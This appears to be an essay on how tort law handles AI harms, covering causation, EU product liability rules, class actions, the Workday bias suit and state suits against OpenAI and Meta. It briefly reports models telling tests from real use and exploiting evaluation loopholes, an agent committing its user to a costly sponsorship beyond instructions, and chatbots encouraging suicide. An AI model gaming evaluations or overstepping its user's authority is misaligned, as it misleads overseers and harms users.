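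The first 900 claims included 14 involving healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Six died in hospital, and only one of the eight survivors recovered enough to live independently. A lawyer or hospital would have seen one freak accident, but reviewers comparing all 14 files could see that sedation had often masked breathing trouble and that staff had been slow to give adrenaline.

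In 1990 the project reported on 1,541 claims. Breathing problems accounted for 522 of them, and 85 percent of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. About three-quarters of the breathing cases had one of three causes: too little ventilation, a breathing tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe, or difficulty inserting the tube. Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most of the injuries from the first two. The society had adopted monitoring standards in 1986 and later strengthened them to require a check for carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the tube is in the right place.

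Deaths and brain damage fell from 56 percent of claims for injuries in 1975 to 27 percent in 2000. When the project's researchers analysed the trend in 2006, they found that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors, although the share of severe injuries that came from breathing problems did fall after the monitors arrived. Drugs, training and equipment were all improving over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the project caused. Claim files also cover only the patients who sued, not the total number who had an anaesthetic, so they can show how people get hurt but not how often.

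Knowing the outcome also biases reviewers. Members of the project's team gave 112 anaesthetists the same case descriptions with different outcomes. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent rather than temporary. Anyone reviewing the file of a chatbot user who died would have the same trouble judging whether the warning signs were clear at the time.

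Pooling files lets the family keep its settlement and privacy while other practitioners learn from the injury, which avoids the conflict between Fiss and his critics. An AI version would be harder to build. A few insurers held most of the anaesthetists' claims and wanted fewer claims, whereas an AI company holds most of its files itself, and sharing them could help the next plaintiff. The anaesthetists also had a professional society that could turn a finding into a standard that hospitals would follow. AI developers would have to create such a body or accept one from a government. Like the anaesthetists' project, an AI version would not make law, so a company that ignored its findings would face consequences only if a later plaintiff used them as evidence in court.

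## Harms that are hard to prove

A victim who refuses every settlement offer and gets the company's files in discovery must still show, in an American civil court, that each element of her case is more likely true than not. In AI cases the damage is often plain, but breach (or, in product liability, a defect) and causation are hard to prove. Causation is harder than it looks because in a negligence suit she must link the injury to the company's carelessness, not only to its AI system.

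Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and he takes it. He proves breach by showing that the company skipped a safety test that a careful developer would have run. He still has to show that the test would have exposed the fault and that the company would then have fixed the model or held it back. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan disputes, thinks AI models are too opaque for anyone to establish this link, and that developers should therefore be strictly liable. The company could also argue that the test would have found nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

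### Where the evidence is missing

MacPherson could show that an inspection would have revealed the bad wood in his Buick's wheel. A language model has no comparable part to inspect. Its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers that training produced, and usually no engineer chose the behaviour that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan, like Abraham and Sharkey, thinks this matters less than people suppose, noting that courts already judge carmakers by their release decisions and the fatality rates of their cars. This argument is convincing on breach, but the man with the overdose must still show what the missing test would have changed.

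The company may hold the records that a person harmed by its AI needs to prove the harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that courts should treat the interaction log as the main evidence when an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks, causes harm. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A full log of that night would show where the agent went beyond its instructions. A user can usually see his own conversation, but the company is more likely to have the agent's intermediate steps, the results of its safety filters, and the number of other people who had the same trouble.

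Several firms may have contributed to a single AI answer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives false advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the developer's is unsettled. A patient who wants to sue both has to work out whether the error came from the original training or from what the local company did afterwards, and a court in her country may have no power over the developer.

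She needs an expert to explain any of this to a jury, and few experts are independent of the industry. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the outside organisations that test models, and may well still own shares in their old employers. These organisations also rely on the companies' goodwill for access. Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

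Finally, a person often acts between the output and the injury, as when a patient swallows the pills or a criminal uses code that a model wrote. The defendant can argue that it could not have foreseen this, or that the criminal would have found another way in. Yao thinks foreseeability is harder to apply to agents because neither the user nor the developer can predict the particular steps an agent will take. The legal scholar Anat Lior has replied that courts can ask a more general question, since everybody can foresee that such systems will sometimes go wrong. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but not to divide the blame. In California, AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

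### "More likely than not" in numbers

Some injuries, such as suicides and missed diagnoses, happen with or without AI. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people suffer one of these each year, and that the rate among users of an AI product is 15 in every 100,000. The product then causes five of every 15 injuries among its users. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, the probability that the product caused any particular injury is 33 percent, so every claimant fails to show that it more likely than not caused their injury.

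If the rate among users is 25, the product causes 15 of every 25 injuries, or 60 percent. Every claimant then wins, including the 40 percent whose injuries had another cause. The table assumes a million users, damages of $1 million per injury, and a lawsuit by every victim.

| Injuries per 100,000 users | Total injuries | Due to the product | Chance that it caused any one injury | Harm the product caused | Damages the company owes |
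|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | 50 | 33% | $50m | $0 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 50% | $100m | $0 |
| 25 | 250 | 150 | 60% | $150m | $250m |

The company pays either nothing or too much. If it reduces the rate from 25 to 20, it owes none of the $250 million, because a probability of exactly half is not "more likely than not". Reducing the rate from 20 to 10 would prevent another 100 injuries but would not lower its damages.

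Some American judges have used a doubling of the risk as the threshold in suits over drugs and chemicals. Claimants differ, though, and the probability could be far above 33 percent for a man with no history of illness whose chat log contains the fatal dose. The rule does the most harm where an injury looks the same whatever caused it. In the suit over Matthew Raine's son, OpenAI alleges in its answer that the boy already had a mental illness, and a jury would have to decide how much that explains.

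These problems affect precedent as well as compensation. If the 150 victims in the first row sued, the courts would record 150 wins for the company. Each would mean only that one claimant could not prove her case, but together they would look like a finding that the product was safe. Jury verdicts make this worse, because another developer cannot tell from a verdict whether the jury thought the company was careful or only doubted that it had caused the injury.

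A judge's written ruling can distinguish a lack of proof from a finding that the defendant acted lawfully, but a hasty reader may miss the difference. One ground for OpenAI's win in *Walters* was that the plaintiff had no evidence of carelessness. A rival could take this as approval of OpenAI's precautions and copy them, even though a later plaintiff with a better expert might show that they were inadequate. Until someone does, companies can mistake unsafe conduct for lawful conduct.

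### Letting a jury infer carelessness

Courts have long used the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* when evidence of breach is missing, and Dickinson lists it among the options for self-driving cars. In the standard example, a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The doctrine usually only allows the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself, although a court can go further and make the defendant prove that it took care.

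Res ipsa loquitur, which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, is less useful for chatbots than for falling barrels. An older version of the doctrine requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that did the harm, and Ramakrishnan points out that this does little to separate careful developers from careless ones. A newer version requires that accidents of that type ordinarily result from carelessness. That is hard to judge when a model encourages a suicide, because hardly anyone understands the causes even as roughly as most people understand why barrels fall.

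Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence, similar to one that many states already have in product liability. A plaintiff who showed that a model had plainly malfunctioned could go to the jury without any further evidence of breach. He suggests two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could combine:

- The model behaves much as a person might, and the behaviour would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
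- The model violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of other people.

Both definitions cover a chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself, or one that agrees with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting to murder him. The family could rely on the transcript and would not need an expert on breach. Ramakrishnan thinks most such families could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but he worries that the expense and uncertainty lower the settlements they can get and may stop some of them from suing.

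Some scholars defend requiring plaintiffs to prove fault because their lawyers then have to find out what the company knew, which benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to impose extra expense on a person with a good claim for everybody else's benefit. He adds that plaintiffs have plenty of reason to investigate even without that requirement, since proof of bad conduct can bring punitive damages. The Raine complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

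His reply covers what lawyers will look for but doesn't address how much the public will see. Under the doctrine, companies would expect to lose more cases and so prefer to settle them. More families would receive money, but courts might explain even less often what a careful developer should have done. The doctrine also covers only blatant failures. A medical chatbot that misses slightly more tumours than it should has not obviously malfunctioned in any one conversation.

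### Relaxing the proof of causation

Judges have also been more flexible about causation than the "more likely than not" rule suggests. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning, because almost no victim could prove it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. It was far from clear that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages.

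Judge Guido Calabresi stated a general version in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), where doctors had prescribed a woman too high a dose of a drug. If an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This would largely solve the problem of the skipped safety test, because testing is meant to catch dangerous advice and the man received such advice after the company skipped the test.

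But Ramakrishnan observes that courts give this leeway mostly to plaintiffs with strong evidence of breach, so the problem with files and experts remains. A family that relied on the malfunction alone might get less leeway. The rule also does not make the damages match the harm. If all 150 claimants in the first row of the table persuaded a jury this way, the company would pay $150 million for $50 million of harm.

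The Supreme Court of California found a more exact answer to a slightly different problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell said that her cancer came from DES, a drug that pregnant women took to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and after so many years she could not identify the maker of her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a fraction of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made her mother's pills. If three companies sold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a drug and a victim won $1 million, they would pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. Over many such cases, each company pays for roughly the harm it did.

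Market-share liability suits AI badly. It worked for the drug DES because the pills were all alike, so a company's share of sales was a fair measure of the danger it had created. AI models differ a great deal in how often they give dangerous advice. A chatbot's user also generally knows which chatbot he used, but cannot prove that it caused his injury, rather than his illness or something else in his life. The doctrine might help the victim of a cyberattack or faked video made with one of several downloadable models, when no one can tell which. Even then, it would treat a developer with good safeguards like one with none. Courts in several other states have refused to adopt the doctrine even for DES.

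The underlying idea is more promising than the doctrine. If a court awarded each of the 150 claimants a third of her damages, the company would pay $50 million, equal to the harm it caused. Some states already award damages in a similar way to patients whose doctors reduced their chance of survival. This approach would require a reliable estimate of the risk, however, and usually only the company has the data to make one.

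### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with several of these gaps by statute. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Liability is strict. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes the defect and the link easier to prove.

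If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it is a million lines of logs. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that guards against that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The last of these is close to what Ramakrishnan wants for American negligence law. Once there is a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

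A broader presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is "likely". This could help claimants a great deal in countries where courts ordinarily require near certainty. It would probably not help those in the first row of the table, since a 33 percent chance is hard to call likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

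The directive also covers many firms in the supply chain. The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, and the victim can recover full damages from either. A third party's contribution to the injury does not reduce what the company owes, although the victim's own fault may.

It has considerable limits. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It does not cover reputational harm or purely financial loss, so neither Mark Walters nor Jake Moffatt could have used it. It also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that AI companies will surely try when a model does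 something unexpected. And when a company loses because it withheld documents, the court need not find out what was wrong with the product. This helps the victim, but other developers learn little except that they should hand over documents.

The rules will also differ between member states at first. Each state has to pass its own law, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported less than four months before the deadline that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Ireland, a common-law country, had not published a draft. Finland and Sweden were proposing an easier version of the "excessive difficulties" test, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits it. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but a substantial update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability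 Directive* (2026), another law firm's guide. AI companies update their models often, so the new rules may soon cover existing chatbots.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to ease the burden of proof in suits that depend on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, and the European Parliament is now arguing about whether that was a mistake. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Part of the argument is about harm that AI agents do to outsiders during testing, before a company sells anything (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Product Liability Directive may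 not cover such harm, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

### Whom jurors blame

In many American states, the jury divides fault by percentage among everyone involved, which determines who pays. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so any blame jurors feel it deserves has to go to somebody else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on who receives that blame.

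Researchers recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm: a scam that used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and some deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last round, participants learned how state rules turn fault into money, and a calculator showed them the effect of their choices.

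About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story, producing 97 judgments that assigned it some fault. In 71 of these (73 percent), the share assigned to the victim, the user or both rose once participants could no longer blame the AI. One participant first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, without the AI, the same participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. In a state that simply deducts the victim's share, that change would cut her compensation for a $100,000 injury from $90,000 to $75,000.

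The 73 percent figure depends on the assumption that the company should absorb all of the AI's blame, a moral position that not everybody shares. Some increase is also unavoidable, because three shares now have to add up to 100. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this by scaling up everyone's share in proportion, the victim or the user still received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent, which is the better figure. The participants also read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue, deliberate together, and are not first asked to blame the AI.

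Nguyen and colleagues suggest that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, which means that the victim can collect the full award from whichever of them has money. They tested whether jurors would inflate a rich company's share of fault just enough to reach a threshold that makes it pay the full award. Among participants who learned about rules with such thresholds, 10 of 258 judgments crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 among those who did not. One participant raised the company's share from 10 percent to 51, the exact threshold. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the results for the rule with the 51 percent threshold are consistent with an increase of up to about 15 percentage points. The proposal would not help a victim when the blame shifts to her, as it did in 40 of the 97 judgments.

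### Why a company might prefer not to know

Most of these remedies need evidence that somebody must first create. Suppose a company suspects that its chatbot raises the risk of injury, and a $2 million study would measure the effect. If the true rate is 25 per 100,000, the study would allow 250 past victims to prove causation, which would cost the company $250 million. Without the study, the victims may have no figures to show a jury. The company could use the study to make the chatbot safer, but that would not undo past injuries.

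Ramakrishnan thinks one of the worst effects of tort liability on AI is that it discourages companies from investigating dangers. A company that investigates creates evidence of causation and also evidence that it knew, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same disincentive, but regulators require chemical companies and carmakers to test or report. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers have no comparable regime. This is slightly overstated, since California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. He is still right that outsiders depend on these companies to discover what their models can do.

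Testing can help protect a company because it is evidence of reasonable care. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues in its defence that GPT-4o passed thorough testing before release, including tests on users' mental health. That protection gives developers a reason to test, but also a reason to choose tests that a model is likely to pass and to stop investigating when the results get worrying.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not remove the problem, even though the company's knowledge would no longer decide whether it was liable. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase the damages, and evidence of causation would become more dangerous to the company because careful behaviour would no longer be a defence. His example is a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights publicly. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used it. If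 it releases the weights, victims will find it much harder to trace an attack to that model, so the need to prove causation gives the developer a reason to make the riskier choice. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will think the release careless.

The European directive deals with part of this. Its defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what science could have found out, so a company can't strengthen that defence by remaining ignorant. But its disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has, so it doesn't help claimants when nobody has run the relevant study.

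Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add penalties if a developer that harmed someone had failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had failed to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay personally. He doubts that this would be enough, because the penalties would apply only after a plaintiff had won, and it is hard to win against a company that has never looked for evidence of harm.

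## Small harms spread over many people

Some people could easily prove their case but have no reason to bring it. Suppose an AI company's customer-service agent wrongly refuses $20 refunds to ten million customers, who lose $200 million in total. If a lawsuit costs $10,000, a customer who is certain to win would still end up $9,980 worse off by suing. Nobody sues, the company keeps the money, and no court rules on whether the refusals were lawful. Priest expected costly bad rules to attract lawsuits, but here the loss is divided among so many customers that none of them has a reason to sue.

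Small-claims courts are cheaper, and Jake Moffatt got his money back from Air Canada in a similar forum. But few people would give up an evening to recover $20, and these rulings do not bind other courts. If a thousand customers sued and each won $20, the company would pay $20,000 and the rulings would create no binding precedent.

### Multiplying the damages

One solution is to award higher damages in the few claims that succeed. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should raise damages to offset an injurer's significant chance of escaping liability. The law review article *Deterrence and Damages* gives the usual formula, the harm divided by the probability of punishment.

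Suppose a company could spend $3 million on checks that would prevent 10,000 injuries costing $1,000 each, or $10 million in all. If only one injury in twenty leads to liability, the company expects to pay $500,000 for 500 injuries, so it skips the checks. If courts awarded twenty times the harm, each of the 500 successful claimants would get $20,000. The company would expect to pay the full $10 million and would buy the checks.

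The extra $19,000 per claimant would be punitive damages, which American courts seldom award on this basis. Polinsky and Shavell note that courts instead consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. A company that carelessly costs millions of people small sums may therefore owe no punitive damages, even where the formula would call for large ones. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish the right people when the defendant is a company, since shareholders and customers often pay instead of the employees at fault.

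The US Supreme Court has also limited the size of these awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it, which lowered its value by about $4,000. BMW had sold roughly a thousand such cars, so he asked for $4 million in punitive damages, and the jury awarded it. The formula would recommend the same amount if no other buyer ever sued. Alabama's highest court halved the award, but the US Supreme Court still found it grossly excessive. The Court later added that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit.

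In exceptional cases, judges allow punitive damages far larger than the compensation for a small harm. In 2003 a federal appeals court let two motel guests bitten by bedbugs each keep $186,000 in punitive damages on top of $5,000 in compensation. The motel had refused to pay an exterminator $500 to spray every room. Judge Richard Posner reasoned partly that the motel might otherwise profit by escaping detection and lawsuits.

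Even a willing judge would find the formula hard to apply, because someone has to estimate how many victims never sued. It also gives absurd results for very small claims. If only one of the ten million customers sued over her refund, she would collect $200 million for a $20 loss. Paying every customer $20 would deter the company just as well.

### Who has a claim to combine

Each of the refund customers can point to the loss on a bank statement, but other thinly spread harms show up only in statistics. Suppose hiring software recommends 10 percent of younger applicants for interview but only 8 percent of equally qualified applicants over 40. If a million people over 40 apply, 20,000 of them miss an interview because of their age. But the software rejects 920,000 of them, and nobody can tell which 20,000 would otherwise have been recommended. The chance that age explains any one rejection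 is about 2 percent, far below the "more likely than not" standard.

Some harms affect things that people share, such as the reliability of search results or the public's trust in photographs. If AI-generated fakes make everyone slightly less willing to believe a real picture, nobody has lost anything of their own. Courts generally turn away private suits over an injury that the whole public suffers alike, and combining the suits doesn't help, because it doesn't give anyone a claim they lacked.

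### Class actions and concrete injury

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. In a suit for damages, the class normally includes all of those people except any who opt out. A law firm might well spend $5 million pursuing the refund company for a share of $200 million. A judge must first certify the class, which in damages cases means finding that the questions its members have in common outweigh their individual ones. That finding would be easy if the same software had refused every refund for the same reason. A judge must also approve any settlement, so its terms are usually public, but approval does not decide who was right.

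Companies can block many class actions with waivers in their terms of service, but only if the customer agreed to those terms. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) links to a report on a case over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, xAI's chatbot subscription. The judge refused to send the case to arbitration because the sign-up page did not display the notice about the terms conspicuously enough. Companies can avoid this outcome by redesigning the page.

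Class members also need a concrete injury. In 2011 a car dealer in Dublin, California, refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit agency, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with the same alert in their files, under a statute that allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation without proof of the amount lost. Legislatures often set such sums so that small claims are worth bringing. The jury awarded more than $60 million in total, which the appeals court cut to about $40 million.

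The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) reversed that judgment by five votes to four. TransUnion had sent misleading reports to other businesses about only 1,853 members of the class. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it during that period, so they could not sue for damages in federal court. The Court accepted that a sufficiently imminent risk of harm can justify a request for a court order to prevent it, but not a claim for money. Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) predicted that this would make it harder to certify classes over bare violations of a statute.

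Suppose an AI tool wrongly labels 8,000 tenants as fraud risks and landlords look at 2,000 of the labels. The company was equally careless with all 8,000 tenants, but under *TransUnion* only the 2,000 whose labels landlords saw can sue it for damages in federal court. State courts are often less strict about who can sue, as JD Supra's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* notes, so some of these cases may move there. Because the precedent concerns who can sue, it gives companies little guidance on how carefully they should match names.

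### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law can address harms that show up only in statistics. Under the theory of disparate impact, plaintiffs can challenge a practice that disadvantages a protected group without having to prove that anyone intended the disadvantage. The court first looks at the results for the group rather than at why a particular applicant was rejected.

Derek Mobley is using this theory against Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. He alleges that its AI recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. In that order, on 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective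 action, which resembles a class action except that people have to opt in, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025) reports that Lin saw the main issue as whether the system disadvantages applicants over 40, which is "susceptible to common proof" however much weight each employer gave the recommendations.

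Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, and that notices might have to go to "hundreds of millions" of people, according to the blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. Just over 15,000 people have joined. That is a large lawsuit, but even if only 100 million people were eligible, less than 0.02 percent of them have joined. Opting in takes effort, and someone who lost a 2 percent chance of an interview has little reason to do it.

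On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, and also to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes that would cover race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny summarises its arguments:

- There is no evidence that the AI features scored most of the people who joined.
- Employers make the hiring decisions, and more than 11,500 organisations use the software, each with its own settings.
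- The plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it.

People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used, so the comparison of employers is less damaging than it sounds. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through at both sets of employers. The missing ages are a bigger problem. Employers have good reasons not to ask applicants their age, but a statistical claim is very hard to prove without ages, so a company that never collects them is hard to sue.

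Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software is biased. She has kept the case broad so far. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. The case may reach an appeal court sooner than *Garcia* could have, because either side can ask for an immediate appeal when a judge grants or refuses a class. That appeal would mainly concern whether the applicants can sue as a group. The more important legal question is whether job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination statute. Appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that applicants cannot.

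Federal agencies will not do much of this work instead. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

### When a state sues

A state attorney general can sue without certifying a class or persuading anyone to opt in, and customers' arbitration agreements do not bind the state. Consumer-protection laws generally let the state collect penalties for deceptive practices without proving what each customer lost. The state can also sue to protect the public as a whole, so it is the most plausible plaintiff when the harm is to something people share.

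On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix explain that some of the complaints, such as those about poor tax advice and damage to users' critical thinking, go beyond what an individual would be likely to sue over. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

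The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, but each state filed in its own courts. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, so courts in nine states were due to consider much the same claims in parallel. Each case could lead to an appellate ruling that is binding only in that state, and the rulings could conflict.

Attorneys general expect to bring more cases, so unlike a bereaved parent, they have a lasting interest in the legal rule. Under Rubin's model, this should improve the law. But an attorney general also has a budget and perhaps an election to think about, and may prefer a large payment this year to a precedent in five years.

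### The states' settlement with Meta

Many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those the states made against Meta, when they accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children. The trial of the first four states' claims opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and was due to last through October. On 26 August Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The judge approved the deal the same day (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Because the case settled, Mark Zuckerberg did not testify and the jury gave no verdict (Jackson, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, 2026).

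Meta will pay the states about $12 billion over ten years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states can spend the money on services such as after-school programmes and mental health care, so it does not go directly to the children who used the apps. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the product changes, most of which must stay in place for ten years. Teenagers in the participating states will have a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, and Meta will block the main features between midnight and 6 a.m. by default.

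Rival companies can learn more from this than from a private settlement, because they know the price and can copy the terms. After *Garcia*, they knew only that somebody had paid something. A designer at another company would find the two-hour limit more useful than the verdict in *K.G.M.*, which came without reasons.

It is still unclear which changes in Meta's settlement the law requires and which the company accepted to end the trial. The deal does not cover infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts, but that does not make it lawful. No court decided whether any of the designs broke the law, so the individuals and school districts still suing Meta cannot rely on the deal as a ruling. An independent auditor will see the company's raw data, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never learn whether the changes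 worked.

The legal scholar Keller (2026) has a more basic objection in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*. She argues that such deals let states obtain rules that the First Amendment might forbid them to pass as laws, and that the people affected, including children, have no real chance to challenge them. She is also troubled that the states profit from imposing one company's terms on its competitors, since Meta will pay roughly another $5 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and make payments of their own. TikTok's September settlement with Alabama has a similar clause. The state gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle.

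Dickinson prefers courts partly because large companies can capture legislatures and agencies. The Meta deal suggests that a large company can also get the rules it wants by settling a lawsuit, with less public debate than a bill would receive. But elected officials negotiated the deal, a judge approved it, and anyone can read it.

Three states stayed out of the deal. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, New Mexico has won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a data privacy case, and Florida is still suing over child safety. If Meta appeals the New Mexico judgment and does not settle first, the appeal judges will have to explain publicly whether the trial court got the law right.

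## Learning from harms that have already happened

Even a patient, well-funded state attorney general normally sues after people get hurt. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, thought that acting after the harm condemned judge-made law as a whole. In 1792 a judge, Sir William Ashhurst, praised the laws of England to a Middlesex grand jury. Bentham wrote a furious reply, *Truth versus Ashhurst*, published only in 1823. He wrote that to break a dog of a habit, "you wait till he does it, and then beat him for it", and argued that judges made law for people in the same way.

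### Rulings that reach backwards

A court decision that changes tort law normally applies to the dispute that produced it, and so to things the defendant did before the decision. William Greenman's wife gave him the Shopsmith in 1955, and the California court announced strict liability in 1963, so the manufacturer lost under a rule that did not exist when it sold the machine. The US Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal statutes does not protect a company in the manufacturer's position. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Supreme Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties in front of it, other courts must apply the rule to every case still open, whenever the events happened. State courts occasionally limit a new tort rule to future injuries.

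The traditional defence is that judges find the law rather than make it. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s taught generations of lawyers, thought judges should follow a precedent unless it was flatly absurd or unjust. On this view, a judge who abandons a bad precedent is only correcting an error about what the law always was. Cardozo and Traynor similarly presented large changes as something courts had been doing for years.

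Bentham thought this was nonsense and wanted a complete written code. *From Blackstone to Bentham* (Oldham, 1991) describes his plan to print the law as charts and hang each one where people needed it: travel law at the turnpike houses, commercial law in the stock exchange and in every trader's shop. Bentham expected Parliament to take up the work once somebody had shown it a single perfect specimen. The judge and economist Richard Posner, whom Oldham quotes, observed that Bentham worried about every monopoly except that of political power. Oldham rightly finds Bentham's faith in an infallible legislature hopelessly naive. But the complaint about the dog doesn't depend on that faith, because someone can doubt that legislators will write a perfect code and still dislike finding out what the law is by losing a lawsuit.

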